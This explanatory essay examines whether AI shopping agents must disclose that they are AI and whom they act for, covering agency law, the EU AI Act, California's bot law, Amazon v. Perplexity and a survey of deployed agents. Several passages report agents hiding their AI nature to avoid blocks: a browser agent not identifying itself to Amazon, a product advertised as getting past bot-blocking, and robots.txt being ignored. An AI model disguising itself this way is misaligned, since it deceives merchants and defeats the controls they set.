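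Desai and Riedl expect most of the solution to come from the systems that already support online shopping. Programs usually communicate through application programming interfaces (APIs), which specify what one program must send to get a response from another. In one example, Marla asks an AI agent to buy a record player for under $500. It finds one for $399 and, once she agrees, sends her card details and credentials to the shop's API, which contacts her bank. In another, Marla sets no price limit, and the agent tries to buy a rare book that competing pricing programs have pushed up to $24 million. Her card company declines the payment. Desai and Riedl conclude that these systems are better at verifying a buyer's identity and ability to pay than a seller questioning a human agent would be. They expect the systems to do more for contract problems than general calls for visibility.

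The argument is strongest when the buyer pays by card at the time of the order. A maker that has already received $18,000 has much less need to know who the hotel is. The argument is weaker for sales on credit, where an approved card does not guarantee the final payment. Payment details can also identify the wrong person. If a purchasing company pays with its own card, the bank can confirm that the company has the money, but not that it is buying for a hotel.

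Desai and Riedl also argue that an AI agent cannot buy anything "without the cooperation of the selling entity". But some AI agents do not need a merchant's API. Kolt describes Operator, which OpenAI released in January 2025, as typing, clicking and scrolling in a browser much as a person does. Desai and Riedl acknowledge that such software can use everything on the web that a human can, and they expect it to improve quickly. They reply that it still has to get past the merchant's login and payment checks.

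Those checks can reveal the principal without revealing the AI. If the hotel's AI agent logs in with the hotel's password, its order looks to the maker like any other order from the hotel. The maker has cooperated in the sense that it accepted the order, but it has not agreed to deal with AI agents and may not know that it has dealt with one.

Desai and Riedl's own footnotes give examples of businesses that did not cooperate. The delivery company Grubhub allegedly listed restaurants without their permission, which led to delayed orders and complaints. Retailers objected to Amazon's AI shopping tool because they did not want it to scrape their websites. Amazon itself sued the AI company Perplexity over shopping agents that allegedly passed as human visitors.

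Chan and colleagues suggest that websites could use tests like CAPTCHAs to find software that behaves like a human visitor, and require an ID from any visitor that fails. An AI agent that passes would not have to show its ID. They regard this approach as a stopgap because software is getting better at passing the tests.

The two sides are closer than Desai and Riedl's criticism of "visibility" suggests. Many APIs already require a key that identifies the user's account, so merchants who rely on APIs already rely on a kind of identifier. Chan and colleagues object that such keys usually work for only one service, so if a shop revokes an AI agent's key, other shops do not find out.

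Desai and Riedl also support disclosure, though they acknowledge that agency law encourages it but does not require it. AI companies commonly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and Desai and Riedl would also have AI agents be loyal to the user and disclose whether they are acting on a user's behalf. Their reasons for supporting disclosure are partly practical. A hotel or restaurant might want to turn away AI agents that abuse its booking rules, and a shop might want to know whether orders from a particular AI agent lead to more returns. Disclosure would also calm fears that AI agents are acting in secret.

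### How people treat an AI counterpart

Users may have a reason to hide that they are using AI. *Adverse Reactions to the Use of Large Language Models in Social Interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered online experiment in which 3,552 people played two-player games for money. The games measured fairness, trust, cooperation and coordination. In some of them, ChatGPT decided for the other player, who was still a person with money at stake.

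Participants who knew that ChatGPT was deciding were less fair, less trusting and less cooperative than those facing a human decision. Participants showed no such reaction when they were unsure whether they faced a human or ChatGPT. They often let ChatGPT decide for them, especially when the other player would not be told.

If businesses react in the same way, users who disclose the AI will get worse terms than those who hide it, so they may stop disclosing it voluntarily. But the experiment used simplified games between anonymous strangers, and a furniture maker selling at a list price has less opportunity to treat an AI agent unfairly. The experiment also did not test whether naming the person behind the AI would restore trust.

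### The case for secrecy

Naming the principal can also raise the price it pays. From the late 1980s to the mid-1990s, a property developer, the Beal Companies, bought about 52 acres in the Allston district of Boston on Harvard University's behalf for $88 million, without telling the sellers who the buyer was. Harvard revealed the purchases in 1997 and defended the secrecy as a way to avoid inflated prices, but city officials and residents were angry that nobody had told them.

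Harvard's savings came at the expense of the landowners, who might have asked for more. Secrecy is easier to defend when a buyer needs many neighbouring plots, because the last owner to sell can otherwise demand a very high price. The hotel needs that protection less, since it can buy chairs from someone else. Still, if the maker saw the hotel's name and quoted $100 a chair instead of $90, the order would cost $2,000 more. AI could make such pricing more common by letting sellers look up each buyer automatically before quoting.

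Disclosing the limits of an AI agent's authority can cost its principal even more than disclosing the principal's name. If the agent reveals that the hotel will pay up to $90 a chair, the maker has little reason to accept $80. A system that confirmed only whether a given price was within the limit would be safer, but if the maker could ask repeatedly, it would soon find the limit.

For individuals, the main concern is privacy. Chan and colleagues point out that even an ID that names nobody can let businesses track an AI agent from one interaction to the next, as cookies do with people browsing the web. Tracking a long-running personal assistant could reveal a lot about what its user wants, and advertisers could try to influence the assistant directly. If the AI company keeps a list matching IDs to users, hackers could steal it or a government could demand it.

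The law already lets human buyers stay silent about their principals, within limits such as § 6.11(4)'s rule on falsely denying that they have one. A general duty for AI agents to name their users would take that freedom from people who use software but not from those who can afford a human broker.

### Identifiers that reveal the user only after a dispute

One compromise is to hide the user's name during the deal and make it available if something goes wrong. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a design from a workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, regulators and industry. A user would register an AI agent with an independent registry and receive a "pairwise pseudonymous identifier", a code that can be traced to the user but does not reveal who they are. In identity systems generally, "pairwise" means each business sees a different code, which makes it harder for businesses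 to combine their records.

The registry could also hold a profile stating who the principal is, what the AI agent may do and which AI model it uses. A seller could ignore the registry, check only that the identifier exists, or ask for particular details. A neutral third party could hold sensitive information and release it only through legal process if the AI agent caused harm. Hadfield and colleagues think industry could start building this system without new legislation.

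Until the registry released the name, the hotel would be an unidentified principal at most. In *Atlantic Salmon*, a public record that the sellers could have searched was not enough to disclose the principal's identity, and a sealed registry entry reveals even less. If the provider were the hotel's legal agent, the provider would therefore remain liable to the maker along with the hotel, unless the maker agreed otherwise.

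The design deals fairly well with the fear of higher prices, because the maker has to quote before it knows who is buying. It does not help a maker that would have refused to supply this hotel, or one that wants to check the hotel's credit before starting work. The registry could meet the second need without naming the hotel by confirming that the buyer had passed a credit check for $18,000. Chan and colleagues similarly suggest revealing only the information relevant to the other party.

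It is less clear what should count as harm. An AI agent that hacks a company's computers obviously causes harm, but a hotel that refuses to pay for chairs might say this is an ordinary dispute about their quality. If the maker needs a court order to learn the hotel's name, legal fees could use up much of its $4,000 claim. The registry could instead agree to release the name whenever an invoice is, say, 60 days overdue. A hotel with a genuine complaint about the chairs would then lose its anonymity before anyone decided who was right, but by then the maker could no longer use the name to raise the price.

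## What must AI agents disclose today, and what do they disclose?

Laws in the European Union and California already require some AI systems to identify themselves as AI, but neither law's text requires an AI agent to reveal whom it acts for. In July 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, approved guidelines that ask AI agents to disclose both that they are AI and whom they act for.

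### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Under Article 50(1) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, the provider of an AI system that interacts directly with people must design it so that those people learn they are dealing with AI. This duty applies wherever the provider is based, if it sells the system in the EU or people use the system's output there. A hotel that uses another company's AI agent has no duty under Article 50(1), but a hotel that builds its own agent and runs it under its own name counts as the provider.

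People must receive clear notice that they are dealing with an AI system no later than their first interaction with it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the example of an email from an AI agent with an AI label at the top. Neither a notice in the terms and conditions nor a vague word such as "assistant" is enough. The system must also disclose that it is an AI when someone asks.

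Article 50(1) has two exceptions. One covers systems that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime, unless the public can use them to report crimes. The other applies when it is obvious that the system is an AI. The Commission would accept that it is obvious only if an average person would have almost no doubt.

The duty also does not cover exchanges between machines that no person is meant to see. If the hotel's AI agent emails the furniture maker's sales manager, he must be told that it is an AI, even though he is acting for a company. If the agent sends the order to the maker's sales software and nobody reads it, Article 50(1) does not apply. Many orders fall between these cases, because software accepts them at night and an employee reads them in the morning. The Commission says that a provider who cannot predict whether its agent will interact with people should make the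 agent identify itself as an AI wherever such interaction is reasonably likely.

Article 50(1), which requires providers to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, has applied since 2 August 2026, the date originally set. The EU amended the Act shortly beforehand, but the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* confirms that the only delay concerned Article 50(2), which requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add those marks.

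The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is the lower of the two. A large provider with a turnover of €1 billion could be fined up to €30 million, and a small one with €10 million up to €300,000. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and anyone can complain to them. A fine would not help a furniture maker recover the $4,000 it lost on the chairs.

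### The Commission's guideline on naming the principal

The Commission goes further for AI agents that make bookings, negotiate contracts or buy things, saying they must disclose "both their artificial nature and the person on whose behalf they are acting". Its reason is the need for transparency about who delegated authority to the agent and who is accountable for what it does. An agent that followed this guideline would normally make its user what the Restatement calls a disclosed principal.

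The guideline's legal basis is weak. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Article 50(1) requires only that people learn they are interacting with an AI system. According to Conventus Law, the word "agent" does not appear in the Act, and the Commission considered adding provisions on agents to the 2026 amendments but decided against it. On its question-and-answer page, the Commission tells providers to disclose AI status and does not mention the principal. A provider whose agent disclosed that it was an AI but did not name its user would therefore have a good argument against a fine.

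How much the agent must reveal is also unclear. "The person" suggests a particular person, so "I am ordering for a client" is probably not enough, but the Commission gives no example. Neither exception to Article 50(1) protects a buyer who wants to stay anonymous to avoid a higher price. The exception for obvious AI systems is also poorly suited to principal disclosure, because a maker who recognises a robotic voice still does not know who is buying. Yet if an agent is so obviously artificial that Article 50(1) does not apply, the provider could argue that it need not name the user either.

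### California's bot law

California's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, which dates from 2018, prohibits using a bot online to mislead a person in California about its artificial identity. The ban applies only if the aim is to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the communication in order to encourage a purchase or sale, or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses that they are using a bot is not liable.

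Disclosure is therefore a defence under this law rather than a general duty. If the hotel's AI agent orders chairs at the list price and deceives nobody about the order, the hotel does not break the law by failing to mention the AI. Where the law applies, it binds the person using the bot, so the hotel would be responsible for its AI agent. Article 50(1) instead puts the duty on the provider.

The definitions narrow the law further. The *2024 California Code* (California Legislature, 2024) defines a bot as an automated online account where "all or substantially all" of the actions are not the result of a person. If the hotel's staff use the same account as its AI agent, the account may not be a bot. A court might also decide that an order is the result of a person if the hotel told the software to place it. "Online" means appearing on a public-facing website or application, which may exclude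 a private email to the maker.

Section 17941 sets no penalty, although a violation might count as an unlawful business practice under the state's general unfair competition law. In 2025, legislators tried to update the bot law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025) noted that the original law mainly targeted deceptive influence on commerce and politics, and that generative AI had since led to many more bots. The bill would have required people who use bots to make specified disclosures and created a civil penalty, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025). The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) shows that the bill stalled in committee on 29 August 2025.

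| Rule | Who has to act | AI-status disclosure | Principal disclosure | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 50(1), EU AI Act | Provider | Required when dealing with people | Not in the text | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Commission guidelines | Provider | Yes | Yes, for AI agents | None of their own, as they are not binding |
| California, section 17941 | Person using the bot | A defence to a claim of deception | No | None in the section |

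### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity shows that a seller can know who its customer is and still object that an AI agent is concealing itself. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an optional AI agent called the Assistant, which can shop on Amazon for the user. According to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, the Assistant takes screenshots of the Amazon page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site (*Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, 2026). Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon.

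Browsers identify themselves to websites with a short piece of text called a user-agent string. The dispute centred on Perplexity's decision not to use a string showing that the customer had activated an AI agent. Such a string would have let Amazon block the Assistant. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products into its store, and it repeated this afterwards. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string after Amazon first blocked the Assistant.

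Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and California's equivalent, which both concern unauthorised access to computers. Amazon argued that Perplexity was responsible for what the Assistant did because Perplexity's servers directed it. Perplexity replied that the Assistant had no intent of its own and only followed the user's instructions. It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address at checkout. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Perplexity also called the lawsuit an attempt to suppress a rival product that undermined Amazon's advertising.

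Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity on 9 March 2026. She found strong evidence that Perplexity was entering customers' accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. The injunction barred Perplexity from using AI agents on Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data the agents had obtained.

The Ninth Circuit put the injunction on hold during the appeal and overturned it on 4 August. It held that Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had accessed its computers, because the customer did so with the Assistant's help. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary customers to criminal liability for helping Perplexity. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place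 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The August ruling sent the lawsuit back to the lower court, so it is not a final judgment on Amazon's claims.

Neither court decided the case on agency law. The appeals court called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", which resembles the Restatement's view of software as an instrumentality. But the court based that description on the word "whoever" in the federal statute and limited its holding to computer access. It left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, and whether the result would change if Perplexity had more control over the Assistant. It did not consider who is bound when the Assistant buys something.

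That question would rarely be difficult to answer on Amazon. The Assistant shops through the customer's own password-protected account, which can store a payment method and delivery address. Unless the customer is buying for someone else, the account identifies the principal even if the software does not identify itself. Amazon instead wanted to know whether an AI was doing the shopping.

Article 50(1) might not have given Amazon that information, because the duty is to inform people and the Assistant deals mainly with a website. But the Ninth Circuit noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon could forbid customers to use AI agents that do not identify themselves, and close the accounts of customers who use them anyway. Customers would then bear the consequences of how Perplexity designed the software.

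### What deployed agents disclose

The broadest survey of existing practice is *The 2025 AI Agent Index* by Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026). It covers 30 prominent AI agents as of 31 December 2025: 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms for automating business tasks. The researchers chose these from 95 candidates, keeping general-purpose products that were publicly available, could work with little supervision and were significant in some way, such as having a developer worth at least $1 billion.

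Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, and another annotator reviewed every entry. One field covered whether the agent identifies itself as an AI to people other than its user, and another covered how it identifies itself to other computers. The researchers relied on public information, including documentation and demos, and did not test how the agents behaved. They wrote "None found" if they found no information and "None" only if they confirmed that a feature was absent.

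Staufer and colleagues found no documented default on disclosure for 21 of the 30 agents. This doesn't establish their conclusion that most agents do not disclose their AI nature by default, because an agent that introduced itself as an AI on every phone call would still be among the 21 if its developer had never documented the behaviour. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct the entries but received substantive comments on only four of the agents.

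Websites can recognise seven of the agents by their published user-agent strings and internet addresses. Six use strings like those of Google's Chrome browser and connect from home or local addresses, so they look like human visitors. This can result from how an agent runs rather than from an attempt to disguise it. Comet runs on the user's own computer, so its requests would come from the user's address even if Perplexity wanted websites to recognise it. But the developer of Browser Use advertises the agent's ability to get past systems that block bots and to browse "like a human".

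Staufer and colleagues also report that Perplexity argues AI assistants "work just like a human assistant" to defend ignoring robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a website automated visitors should avoid. In court, however, Perplexity called its Assistant "mere computer software". Under agency law, only a human assistant could be liable for an order.

Developers of business platforms generally leave it to their customers to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. Article 50(1) now requires providers in the EU to build that disclosure into their systems, so they can no longer leave it entirely to customers. The Index describes the market seven months before that duty applied, so it cannot show whether providers now comply. None of its 45 fields records whether an agent names its principal, the user.

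### What a signed web request proves

Of the 30 agents, only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signs its web requests, using a standard called HTTP Message Signatures. A digital signature depends on two matching keys. The signer uses a private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone can check the result with the public key. Suppose the hotel uses ChatGPT Agent to order 200 chairs on the maker's website:

1. The hotel tells ChatGPT Agent what to buy.
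2. ChatGPT Agent contacts the maker's website and attaches a signature to each request.
3. The website checks the signature against the published public key.
4. If they match, the maker knows that the request came from ChatGPT Agent.

The maker therefore learns that it is dealing with an AI and that OpenAI is the provider. The signature is better evidence of this than a user-agent string, which any program can copy. But the hotel has not signed anything, and the signature does not show which ChatGPT Agent user sent the request or what the hotel authorised. Although ChatGPT Agent asks its user to approve sensitive steps such as checkout, the signature does not prove that the hotel agreed to pay $90 a chair.

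The maker can get the hotel's name from another source, such as a customer account. The table compares the two kinds of evidence.

| What the maker learns | From the signature | From the hotel's login |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent sent the order | Yes | No |
| Who provides the agent | Yes | No |
| Who the user is | No | The account holder |
| What the user authorised | No | No, unless the account has set limits |

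Even together, the signature and the login can mislead the maker. If a former hotel employee still has the password and uses ChatGPT Agent to order chairs, the signature is genuine and the login works, but the hotel did not authorise the order. The login would still be useful evidence if the maker tried to attribute the order to the hotel under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act.

A provider might also hesitate to sign requests because a shop that can recognise an AI agent can refuse to deal with it. A signature alone does not satisfy Article 50(1) when the agent deals with people, because the European Commission does not accept machine-readable marks that people cannot perceive. The maker's staff would need to see a message such as "An AI agent placed this order".

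The Commission suggests a system that could carry more information, in which EU digital identity wallets, and the business wallets it has proposed, hold electronic attestations of an AI agent's identity, attributes and authorisations. An attestation from the hotel could in principle show the maker who was buying and that the agent had authority to pay $90 a chair, though the hotel might not want to reveal its limit.
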